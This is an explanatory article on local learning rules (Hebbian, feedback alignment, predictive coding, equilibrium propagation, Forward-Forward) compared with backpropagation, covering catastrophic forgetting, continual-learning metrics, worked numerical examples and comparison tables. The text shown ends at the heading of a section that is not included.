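# Biologically plausible learning rules: online learning, catastrophic forgetting and comparison with backpropagation

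## What are local learning rules, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it, and the network learns by changing these weights. A learning rule is a formula for how much to change each weight after an example. Nearly all networks in practical use learn by backpropagation, which carries the error at the network's output backwards, layer by layer, to compute how each weight affected that error. A local learning rule instead changes each weight using only quantities available at that connection, mainly the activity of the two units it joins, sometimes with one extra signal that reaches the whole network.

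Backpropagation and local rules both address credit assignment, the problem of working out which of a great many weights are responsible for an error and how each should change. Brains solve some version of this problem, and most neuroscientists doubt that they do it by backpropagation, which is one reason for the interest in local rules. The other is the engineering hope that a machine with such a rule could learn continuously from unlabelled experience without losing what it learned before, as animals seem to. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026), a review of these methods, describes online updating as their natural setting. The hope combines several claims that need separate evidence.

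### One backpropagation update

Networks usually arrange their units in layers. In a two-layer network an input $x$ (the pixels of an image, say) passes through a first set of weights $W_1$ to a hidden layer, and from there through a second set $W_2$ to the output:

$$z = W_1 x, \qquad h = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit, and the constant offsets that most networks add are left out. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared distance between the output $\hat{y}$ and the correct answer $y$, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2$.

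Training lowers the loss by moving each weight a little against its derivative. For the second set of weights this is easy. Writing $e = \hat{y} - y$ for the output error, the derivative is the error at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. For the first set the chain rule adds a step, because those weights affect the loss only through everything that comes after them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = e\,h^{\top}, \qquad \delta = (W_2^{\top} e)\odot\sigma'(z), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \delta\,x^{\top}$$

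The symbol $\odot$ means unit-by-unit multiplication, and $\delta$ is each hidden unit's contribution to the error. Every weight then changes by $-\eta$ times its derivative, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Deeper networks repeat the middle formula once per layer.

The difficulty appears even in a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. With an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 2, and a target of 0, the output is 1, so the error is 1. The second weight's derivative is the error times the hidden activity, or 0.5. The first weight's derivative is the error times *the second weight* times the input, or 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to 0.3 and 1.95, and the output falls to 0.585. If the second weight had been −2 and the error the same, the first weight would have moved in the opposite direction, but the sign of the second weight is not available at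 the first connection.

Backpropagation is also computationally efficient, and any rival has to compete with that efficiency. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, point out that it calculates every derivative with about as much computation as one more forward pass, since each unit's error is used for all the weights leading into it.

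### Why brains probably cannot run it literally

The main difficulty is the term $W_2^{\top} e$, which requires feedback connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones. This is called the weight transport problem. There is little anatomical evidence for such connections. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, notes that two-way connections in the cortex are more common than chance would predict, but they are not always present, and where they exist, the two directions do not match precisely in strength or even in sign.

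A second objection applies even if the feedback weights are correct. The error that reaches a hidden unit depends on the activities and weights of every layer downstream, but experimental evidence suggests that a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, perhaps modulated by a chemical signal that spreads widely.

Backpropagation also has a timing problem. It finishes a forward pass before starting a backward pass, and the network has to store the hidden activities $h$ and $z$ in between. Cortical circuits operate continuously, with no known switch between two such phases, and by the time an error came back, a neuron would normally be responding to something else.

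These objections apply to the textbook procedure. Brains might still follow the gradient of some loss by other means, and several local rules are designed to recover the same gradient that backpropagation computes. A rule can also avoid one objection but not another, for example by dropping the matched feedback weights while keeping the two phases.

### Degrees of locality

Authors use "local" in at least three senses. In the strict sense, a rule is local if each weight's change depends only on the weight itself and the activity of the two units it connects. The simplest Hebbian rule, $\Delta W_{ij} = \eta\, x_i x_j$, is local in this sense. It strengthens a connection when both units are active together.

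A looser definition of "local" also allows one signal broadcast to the whole network. Scardecchia describes a reward-modulated rule that multiplies three things: the sending unit's activity, the receiving unit's departure from its own recent average, and a number that equals 1 when reward is above its recent average and 0 otherwise. This last number is the same everywhere in the network, much as neuromodulators such as dopamine are thought to work. Some methods stretch the definition by broadcasting much more information than a single reward. Direct feedback alignment, for example, sends the entire output error, one number per output unit, to each hidden layer through fixed random connections.

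In the loosest sense, a learning rule is local if each layer has its own objective and needs no error from the layers above it. A weight's change may still depend on a total over the whole layer. The Forward-Forward algorithm is local in this sense. It trains each layer to be strongly active for real data and weakly active for contrasting data.

Equilibrium propagation compares two settled states of the same network. The comparison at each connection uses only the two units it joins, but the connection must somehow retain their first state until the network reaches the second. Scardecchia therefore classes the original version as local in space but not in time.

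### Four properties that often run together

Locality concerns what information a weight change uses. Much of the enthusiasm for local rules depends on the easy but mistaken assumption that locality implies three other properties.

*Online* describes when learning happens. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that online learning generally means that the network sees each training example only once, while streaming learning means that examples arrive one at a time. *Unsupervised* describes where the teaching signal comes from, and an unsupervised rule needs no correct answers. *Resistant to forgetting* describes a result, which is measured by testing the network on old material.

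Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, likewise distinguish a rule's scope from its timing requirements and from the source of its objective. The Hebbian rule is local and unsupervised, while equilibrium propagation is local but supervised, because it needs a target to nudge the output towards. Backpropagation is not local, but it can run online. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, ran it online on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They made twenty tasks by rotating the digits through twenty different angles and gave an ordinary network a single pass through 1,000 examples of each. In these online runs, the network reached 83% accuracy when the examples from all tasks were shuffled together (i.i.d. data, the usual condition of training), but only 53% when the tasks came in sequence, where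 it had trouble with old tasks.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting has been known since the late 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that made it famous. They trained a standard backpropagation network on the 17 addition facts involving the number one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 facts involving two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

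In a 1959 experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. The network's forgetting is called *catastrophic* in contrast to this gradual loss.

People who worked with these networks expected some interference, meaning unwanted change to old answers as a side effect of learning new ones, but the collapse surprised them. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. The network also has enough capacity for both sets of material, since it learns both well when training mixes them. French attributes the forgetting to the use of one set of shared weights to store everything, which makes networks useful by letting them generalise but also lets any new lesson disturb every old one. Others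 at the time blamed backpropagation itself, and a version of that dispute continues in the current literature on local rules.

French's review suggests that forgetting in networks can be less complete than it looks, and that animals may also forget catastrophically. Networks that fail every old item can sometimes relearn them all very quickly, so a test of recall alone exaggerates the loss. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, took as long to go back to 40 as they had taken to switch the first time, as if they had forgotten the original interval. Rats that learned both intervals together could switch between them rapidly. French thinks overwriting is a reasonable explanation for the slow return to 40 seconds, though far from proven.

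Forgetting is easy to prevent by freezing a network's weights, but then the network can't learn anything new. The difficulty of learning from new input without losing earlier learning is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

### Three versions of the same test

How badly a network forgets depends on what the test requires it to do. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios, usually illustrated with Split-MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each and presents the tasks in order.

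In *task-incremental* learning, the network is told at test time which task it is doing. On Split-MNIST, where it trains on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, a network shown a 3 only has to decide between 2 and 3. Older papers call this multi-head testing, because each task usually has its own output units. In *domain-incremental* learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the network is not told the task. On Split-MNIST, it classifies each digit as even or odd. In *class-incremental* learning, the network must choose among all ten digits, again without being told the task. This is the hardest version, because the network must distinguish digits such as 1 and 2 that never appeared in the same stage of training.

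"Task-incremental" is easily confused with "task-based", which means only that the training data come in blocks with clear boundaries. All three scenarios can occur with or without boundaries. The stream of data an animal meets has neither labels nor boundaries, so learning from it is harder than anything in the standard Split-MNIST protocol.

### Measuring what is lost

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Average accuracy at the end is

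$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

This figure hides a good deal. A network that learned the first of two tasks perfectly and never learned the second has the same average as one that learned the second and lost the first. Two further measures look at old tasks directly. Backward transfer, in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition, compares final accuracy on each earlier task with accuracy just after training on it:

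$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

Negative values mean forgetting. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure instead from the best accuracy the network ever had on the task, and with the opposite sign, so that positive values mean forgetting:

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{k<T} a_{k,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

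In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after training on each of four tasks in turn. Forgetting is 0.3, the drop from the peak of 0.8 to the final 0.5. The same task contributes −0.2 to backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy with the initial 0.7 and so leaves out the rise to 0.8.

Neither measure means much alone. In the rotated-digit experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found a backward transfer of −0.08 with one pass through each task and −0.40 with five. The single-pass network forgot less, but it also had less to lose, since the average accuracies (0.53 and 0.43) imply that it scored only about 0.61 on each task just after learning it, against 0.81 for the five-pass network. A rule that learns slowly or poorly will appear to forget little, which matters whenever a local rule seems to retain more than backpropagation. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore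 also report *intransigence*, the shortfall on a new task relative to a network trained on all the data so far. For a whole sequence, the corresponding reference is the joint-training ceiling, the accuracy the same network reaches when it trains on all the tasks at once.

### The standard remedies

Replay mixes examples of earlier material into the new training. The examples can come from a small store of real data or from a second model that learns to generate imitations. Replay does not have to repeat everything, because keeping a skill generally takes less training than acquiring it. However, it requires continual retraining on old material, and storing old data is not always permitted or practical.

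Another family of methods penalises changes to important weights. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, with weights at $\theta^{*}_{A}$, training on task B minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\right)^2$$

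Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. The spring's stiffness $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, an average squared gradient that estimates how sensitive the network's outputs on task A are to that weight. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The stiffness has to differ between weights, because when Kirkpatrick and colleagues protected all weights equally, the network kept more of task A but could not learn task B properly. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that gradients are close to zero at the end of successful training, so the computed importance and the resulting protection can almost vanish.

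The last approach gives each task its own capacity. In the extreme case, each task has a separate network, which rules out forgetting. Less extreme versions switch on a different subset of hidden units for each task, or prune the network after each task and freeze the remaining weights. All of these methods require the task's identity to select the right network, units or weights.

In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues compared these remedies on Split-MNIST under all three scenarios, using backpropagation throughout. The figures are final test accuracies in per cent.

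| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training (ceiling) | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Guessing scores 50% in the first two columns, so 60.1% is only about 10 points above chance. The 19.9% is about what a network would get by assigning every image to one of the last two digits it saw. EWC appears to solve the problem in the first column, although five small separate networks with no anti-forgetting mechanism do slightly better. It does almost nothing in the third column. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that the reason is structural, because preserving the weights that separate 0 from 1 while learning to separate 2 from 3 never teaches a network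 to separate 1 from 2. Replay works well in every column while storing under 2% of the original images, but digits are easy to classify. On a harder class-incremental test with 100 kinds of colour photograph, the same replay method reached 37.6% against a ceiling of 49.8%, while EWC reached 8.2%, barely above the 7.7% of a network with no protection.

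## How do the main local learning rules work?

The remedies for forgetting in that comparison all add protection to backpropagation, whereas local rules replace it. Each local rule therefore needs another way to determine how a connection several layers from the output should change. Hebbian rules do not use the output error. Feedback alignment sends the error back through random connections, while predictive coding and equilibrium propagation let it spread through the network's own activity. The Forward-Forward algorithm gives each layer a separate goal.

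### Hebbian learning

For a neuron with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and output $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the simple Hebbian rule changes each weight by $\eta\, x_i y$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This rule is unstable because larger weights produce a larger output, which produces larger weight changes. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, note that this loop eventually drives many weights to infinity.

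In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja proposed what became the standard repair, a decay term that grows with the output:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, y\,(x_i - y\,w_i)$$

The decay uses only the neuron's output and the weight itself, so the rule is still local in the strict sense. For small steps, the squared length of the weight vector changes by about $2\eta y^2(1 - \lVert w \rVert^2)$, so the length grows when it is below one, shrinks when it is above one, and settles at one. The direction also settles, and if the inputs average zero, it settles on their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. For example, a neuron whose two inputs usually rise and fall together by equal amounts ends with weights of about 0.71 and 0.71 (or −0.71 and −0.71), and its output measures what the inputs have in common.

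A whole layer of such neurons would be wasteful, because they would all learn the same direction. Competition between neurons prevents this. In the winner-take-all version, only the neuron $k$ that responds most strongly to an input learns from it:

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(x - w_k)$$

In competitive learning, the neuron that responds most strongly to an input wins, and its weights move slightly towards that input. After many inputs, each neuron represents the average of one cluster of inputs. This is close to running k-means clustering one example at a time. Softer versions, such as the multilayer method SoftHebb, let several neurons learn in proportion to their share of the response. In the cortex, inhibitory neurons could select the winner by suppressing the weaker responders, though simulations usually just search the layer for the largest value.

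Hebbian learning needs no labels and no backward signal, which makes it the easiest of the five families to imagine in a brain. But a hidden neuron gets no information about whether its feature is useful. If brightness varies more than shape in a set of photographs, Oja's rule will pick out brightness even when the task depends on shape. Researchers therefore usually add a final layer trained on labels.

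### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, kept most of backpropagation and changed one matrix. The forward pass and the update of the output weights stay the same. For the hidden layer, a fixed random matrix $B$ takes the place of the transposed forward weights $W_2^{\top}$:

$$\delta = (B e)\odot\sigma'(z), \qquad \Delta W_1 = -\eta\,\delta\, x^{\top}$$

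This removes the weight transport problem, but it is less obvious why the network should learn anything. Leaving the nonlinearity aside, the random signal $Be$ pushes the hidden layer in broadly the right direction if it lies within 90° of backpropagation's signal $W_2^{\top}e$ (that is, if $e^{\top}W_2Be > 0$). In a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, Lillicrap and colleagues found that the angle began at about 90°, so the early hidden updates did not help, but then it shrank. Because the feedback matrix never changed, the forward weights must have changed in a way that brought the two signals closer together.

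A short calculation shows how. Suppose that all the forward weights of a linear network start at zero and that it sees the same example twice. The first time, the hidden units are silent, so $W_2$ stays at zero while $W_1$ becomes $-\eta\, B e\, x^{\top}$. The second time, the hidden activity is $h = -\eta\lVert x\rVert^2 Be$, and the ordinary update of the output weights gives

$$\Delta W_2 = -\eta\, e\,h^{\top} = \eta^2\lVert x\rVert^2\, e\,e^{\top}B^{\top}$$

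The random feedback has changed the hidden activity, which has in turn changed the output weights. The quantity $e^{\top}W_2Be$ now equals $\eta^2\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert e\rVert^2\lVert Be\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative.

Lillicrap and colleagues trace how the two forward weights change during training in a network with one neuron per layer that learns to copy its input. The weights move along a parabola. With a feedback weight of 1 and both forward weights starting at zero, the output weight is always half the square of the input weight, and training ends with the output weight at about 0.79 and the input weight at about 1.26. With a feedback weight of −1, both end up negative, so the output weight takes the sign of the feedback weight in each case. A small region of starting weights leads to solutions where these signs disagree, but starting near zero avoids it.

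The output weights must both align with the feedback and solve the task. In *Align, then memorise* (2021), Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the output weights of two-layer networks first grow in the direction of the feedback, then give up some of that alignment to fit the data. Many different weight settings usually fit equally well, and the random feedback determines which one the network reaches. When Refinetti and colleagues trained four-layer networks from different starting points, those with the same feedback ended with similar weights (a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 1). Pairs trained by backpropagation reached a similarity of at most 0.01.

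This also explains why spare neurons help. Many networks use rectified units, which output zero when their total input is negative. In such a network, a hidden unit is useful only if its random feedback has the sign that the solution requires. Refinetti and colleagues give the example of a three-unit network learning a task that needs two positive output weights. It succeeds only if at least two of its three feedback weights are positive, which happens half the time. A larger network is more likely to have enough units with feedback of the right sign.

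In a deeper network, feedback alignment passes the error through a chain of random matrices. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the chain. In his method, DFA, each hidden layer $l$ receives the output error directly through its own random matrix:

$$\delta_l = (B_l\, e)\odot\sigma'(z_l)$$

All hidden layers can then update at the same time. Nøkland describes this error signal as "almost local". It is not fully local because every hidden neuron still needs its own mixture of all the output errors. Neither method solves the timing problem. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) reports that the original chained version also fails to reach good accuracy in deeper networks and performs worse when data is limited.

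### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) describes its central idea as a hierarchy in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and passes only its prediction errors upwards. Neural activity changes quickly to reduce the errors, and the weights change slowly. In this form, the network learns by predicting its input, so it needs no labels. Versions proposed as alternatives to backpropagation usually run the predictions from input to output instead, so at test time they compute exactly what an ordinary network computes.

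Let $h_0$ be the input and $h_l$ the activity of layer $l$. Each layer has an error, the difference between its actual activity and the activity that the previous layer predicts, and the energy adds up the squares:

$$\varepsilon_l = h_l - \sigma(W_l h_{l-1}), \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert \varepsilon_l\rVert^2$$

(The last layer often omits $\sigma$.) Training on an example starts with a forward pass, after which every layer matches its prediction and every error is zero. The standard method then fixes the output units at the correct answer, which creates an error at the last layer. While the weights stay still, the hidden activities settle by moving downhill on the energy:

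$$\frac{dh_l}{dt} = -\varepsilon_l + W_{l+1}^{\top}\left(\varepsilon_{l+1}\odot\sigma'(W_{l+1}h_l)\right)$$

The first term pulls a layer towards the prediction it receives. The other pulls it towards whatever activity would reduce the next layer's error. Once these pulls balance, each weight changes by the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end:

$$\Delta W_l = \eta\left(\varepsilon_l\odot\sigma'(W_l h_{l-1})\right)h_{l-1}^{\top}$$

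*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) uses a linear network small enough to work through by hand. One input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs, and all three weights are 1. With an input of 1, both outputs are 1. The targets are −1 and 1, so the first output is 2 too high and the second is already correct.

With the outputs fixed at their targets, the energy depends only on the hidden activity $h$:

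$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1-h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)^2$$

Its slope is $3h - 1$. The hidden unit starts at 1, and if each step moves it by −0.2 times the slope, it goes to 0.6, 0.44 and 0.376, and settles at 1/3. The error is now −2/3 at the hidden unit, −4/3 at the wrong output and +2/3 at the correct one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become:

- input to hidden: $1 + 0.1 \times (-2/3) \times 1 = 0.933$
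- hidden to the wrong output: $1 + 0.1 \times (-4/3) \times 1/3 = 0.956$
- hidden to the correct output: $1 + 0.1 \times 2/3 \times 1/3 = 1.022$

After the predictive coding update, a new forward pass gives outputs of 0.892 and 0.954. One step of backpropagation at the same learning rate gives weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and outputs of 0.64 and 0.80. Backpropagation corrects the wrong output by much more, but it also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.80, because both outputs share the input weight. Predictive coding partly compensates for this by strengthening the correct output's own weight. For each unit that the wrong output improves, the correct output worsens by 0.42 under predictive coding and 0.56 under backpropagation.

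The weight update is local, but the settling equation contains the transposed weights $W_{l+1}^{\top}$, so predictive coding in this form still needs feedback connections that match the forward ones. It also needs neurons, or parts of neurons, that represent errors separately from activity, and enough time to settle before the input changes.

### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, start from a network in which every connection runs both ways with the same weight. Each neuron has an internal state $u_i$, comparable to a voltage, and a firing rate $\rho(u_i)$. The energy, of a kind named after the physicist John Hopfield, is

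$$E = \sum_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2}u_i^2 - b_i\,\rho(u_i)\right) - \sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\rho(u_i)\rho(u_j)$$

where $b_i$ is a constant offset for each neuron and the second sum counts each pair of neurons once. The energy is low when neurons with strong positive connections are active together. With the input held fixed, the other neurons move downhill on $E$, which amounts to adding up their inputs while leaking back towards rest, as in a standard simple model of a neuron. They settle in the *free state* $u^0$, and the activity of the output units there is the network's prediction.

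Training then adds a small multiple $\beta$ of the loss to the energy. This pulls each output unit gently towards its target, and the disturbance spreads backwards through the two-way connections until the network reaches a *nudged state* $u^{\beta}$. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two states:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{\beta}\left(\rho(u_i^{\beta})\rho(u_j^{\beta}) - \rho(u_i^{0})\rho(u_j^{0})\right)$$

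The equilibrium propagation update is a Hebbian update in the nudged state, which has slightly lower loss, minus a Hebbian update in the free state. Scellier and Bengio proved that it becomes gradient descent on the loss as $\beta$ approaches zero. The same neural dynamics make the prediction and carry the error, so the network needs no special circuit for a backward pass.

In practice the nudge cannot be infinitely small, because its effect would vanish in rounding errors before it reached the early layers. Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, showed that a finite nudge adds an error to the gradient that is proportional to $\beta$. Their centred version cancels it by adding a third phase, which pushes the outputs away from the target, and comparing the two nudged states:

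$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{2\beta}\left(\rho(u_i^{\beta})\rho(u_j^{\beta}) - \rho(u_i^{-\beta})\rho(u_j^{-\beta})\right)$$

The remaining error is proportional to $\beta^2$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this change took a deep network from near chance to almost the accuracy of its backpropagation counterpart. Nudging only once per example, in a random direction, takes less computation, and the errors still cancel on average. Laborieux and colleagues found that this made training noisy. How well it works may depend on the network. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) found random nudging nearly as good as the centred version in predictive coding networks, even on more than a million full-size photographs.

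Scellier and Bengio suggest that a synapse could avoid storing the free state by following the rate of change of $\rho(u_i)\rho(u_j)$ throughout the nudged phase, since these small changes add up to the same difference. Some signal must still switch off the synapse's learning during the free phase. Another difficulty is that the weights must be equal in both directions. Laborieux and colleagues gave the two directions separate starting weights, then applied identical updates and equal decay to both, and the weights converged. This relaxes the requirement on the initial weights, but the two directions must still share their updates.

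### From a tiny nudge to a fixed output

Contrastive Hebbian learning, an older relative of equilibrium propagation, uses the same kind of difference but holds the outputs exactly at their targets in the second phase. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues showed that predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning all recover the backpropagation gradient if the second state is very close to the free state.

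This happens because the forces inside the network cancel in the free state. When the nudge begins, the pull of the loss is the only unbalanced force, and as it spreads backwards, the first movement of each layer follows backpropagation's error signal. In the toy network, the energy slope at the hidden unit was 2 at the start of settling, which is exactly the error that backpropagation sends there. As the unit moves further, the internal forces push back and the match gets worse, but if the nudge is tiny, the network settles before this matters.

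The transition becomes visible when the toy network's outputs are nudged instead of fixed. The table shows the change in each weight before it is multiplied by the learning rate. In the nudged rows, the change is also divided by the size of the nudge.

| Method | Input weight | Weight to wrong output | Weight to correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| Nudge of 0.01 | −1.94 | −1.92 | +0.02 |
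| Nudge of 0.1 | −1.54 | −1.42 | +0.12 |
| Outputs fixed to target | −0.67 | −0.44 | +0.22 |

The centred formula does better at both nudge sizes, giving −2.20 for the input weight with a nudge of 0.1 and −2.002 with a nudge of 0.01. In a four-layer network trained on MNIST with a nudge of 0.01, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues found that the cosine between the predictive coding update and the true gradient stayed above 0.999 throughout training. A network trained with a rule this close to backpropagation should also forget as one trained with backpropagation does.

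Weak feedback has the same effect as a tiny nudge, because even a fixed output then barely disturbs the earlier layers. In 2003, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung used weak feedback to prove that contrastive Hebbian learning is equivalent to backpropagation. Scellier and Bengio object that the proof needs infinitesimal feedback weights and learning rates that grow exponentially for layers further from the output.

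When the outputs are fully fixed and the feedback has normal strength, the equivalence fails, and the method minimises something else. For linear predictive coding networks, Oliviers and colleagues give an exact formula for the energy after settling. With $r = y - \hat{y}$ as the difference between the target and the original prediction, it is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^{\top}S^{-1}r, \qquad S = I + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}M_l M_l^{\top}$$

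where $M_l$ is the product of all the weight matrices after layer $l$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the sum, $S$ would equal $I$ and the energy would be backpropagation's squared error. The sum measures how strongly changes in the hidden layers move each combination of outputs, and $S^{-1}$ discounts the error accordingly. In the toy network it turns the original error of (−2, 0) into (−4/3, 2/3). The correct output now has an error of its own, which is why its weight changed in the worked example.

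A network with a Hopfield energy may instead settle in a low-energy region unrelated to the free state once its outputs are fixed. The difference between the two states is then a poor indication of how the weights should change, and learning usually deteriorates. Nudging the outputs only slightly towards their targets avoids this by keeping the two states close together.

Nudging also works with any differentiable loss, including the cross-entropy loss that most image classifiers use, while fixing the outputs allows no separate choice of loss. Kerjan and colleagues compared nudging with a weaker form of clamping that holds the outputs partway to the target. The methods performed about equally on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On a harder set with 1,000 classes, nudging with cross-entropy did clearly better in every variant except the one that always nudges towards the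 target.

### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton, in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on different data. One pass uses real examples, and the other uses contrastive or "negative" examples, which resemble real data but are wrong in some way. Each layer learns to tell them apart using its *goodness*, usually the sum of its squared activities. It converts this score into a probability that the input is real:

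$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G-\theta)}}, \qquad G = \sum_j h_j^2$$

Here $\theta$ is a threshold. The weights change to raise $p$ on real data and lower it on negative data. For rectified units, following the gradient of the log-probability gives this update for the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \begin{cases} \;\;\,2\eta\,(1-p)\,x_i h_j & \text{for real data}\\ -2\eta\,p\,x_i h_j & \text{for negative data}\end{cases}$$

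The product $x_i h_j$ is the Hebbian term, and the factor in front makes the layer learn most from its mistakes. If the goodness is 5 and the threshold is 4, $p$ is 0.73. The weight update is then scaled by 0.27 for a real example, which the layer already classifies correctly, and by 0.73 for a negative example, which it misclassifies. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out that the rule is not Hebbian in the classical sense, because updating each connection requires a total over the whole layer.

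A layer that has learned its task is strongly active for real data, so a layer stacked on top of it could separate the two kinds of data by the overall level of activity alone, without learning any new features. Hinton prevents this by scaling each layer's activity vector to a standard length before passing it on, so the next layer receives only the pattern of relative activity.

The choice of negative data determines what the network learns. For learning without labels, Hinton made negative images by combining large irregular patches of one handwritten digit with the rest of another. These hybrids have realistic strokes but unrealistic overall shapes, so the layers have to learn about shape to tell them from real digits. For supervised learning, he wrote the label into the first ten pixels of each image, using the correct label for real data and a wrong one for negative data. To classify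 a new digit, the network runs once with each possible label and selects the one that gives the highest total goodness across all hidden layers except the first.

*Activation Learning by Local Competitions* (2022) presented similar ideas at about the same time. Its method starts from a local rule based on competition between neurons and arrives at the same sum of squared activities as an estimate of an input's probability. It trains all its layers together, whereas the basic Forward-Forward algorithm trains each layer independently.

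Because each layer trains independently, it needs no stored activities or information about what the rest of the network computes, so the method still works if an unknown physical process sits between two layers. However, earlier layers cannot adapt to later ones. Hinton addresses this with a recurrent version that treats an image as a video of identical frames and gives each layer input from the layer above at the previous time step.

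It is unclear where a brain would get the negative data that the Forward-Forward algorithm needs. In *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback*, Srinivasan, Mignacco and colleagues (2023) regard generating corrupted examples and alternating them with real ones as biologically unrealistic. Hinton suggests that the negative passes might happen offline. Srinivasan and colleagues study a related rule, PEPITA, which needs no invented data. Its second pass uses the same input, modified by the output error sent through a random matrix. They show that PEPITA closely approximates feedback alignment with feedback weights that change during learning. Unlike Forward-Forward, PEPITA has to retain activity from the first pass.

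### Signals and costs compared

The settling methods are slow to simulate on digital hardware. Kerjan and colleagues found that training worked best with about as many settling steps as layers, since the nudge has to travel from the last layer to the first. Their ten-layer network took 36 hours to train with backpropagation on one graphics processor, 10 days with a single nudge per example and 18 days with the centred version, although they expect better-optimised code to be faster. Scellier and Bengio hope analogue circuits could avoid much of this computation by settling physically.

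| Family | Error signal used | Labels needed | Phases | Cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, Oja, winner-take-all | None | No | One forward pass | About one forward pass |
| Feedback alignment | Output error, passed back layer by layer through random weights | Yes | Forward pass, then feedback | Similar to backpropagation |
| DFA | Output error, sent directly to each layer through random weights | Yes | Forward pass, then broadcast | Similar to backpropagation, but hidden layers can update in parallel |
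| Predictive coding | Prediction error at each layer | Yes for classification; no when predicting its own input | Forward pass, then settling with the output fixed | Many passes, roughly one per layer |
| Equilibrium propagation | Difference between two settled states | Yes | Free and nudged; the centred version adds a third | About 7 to 12 times backpropagation in Kerjan and colleagues' network; networks whose free state must also settle need extra steps |
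| Forward-Forward | Each layer's goodness on real and negative data | Optional | Two forward passes | About two forward passes, plus making negative data |

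## Does a rule forget less because it is local?

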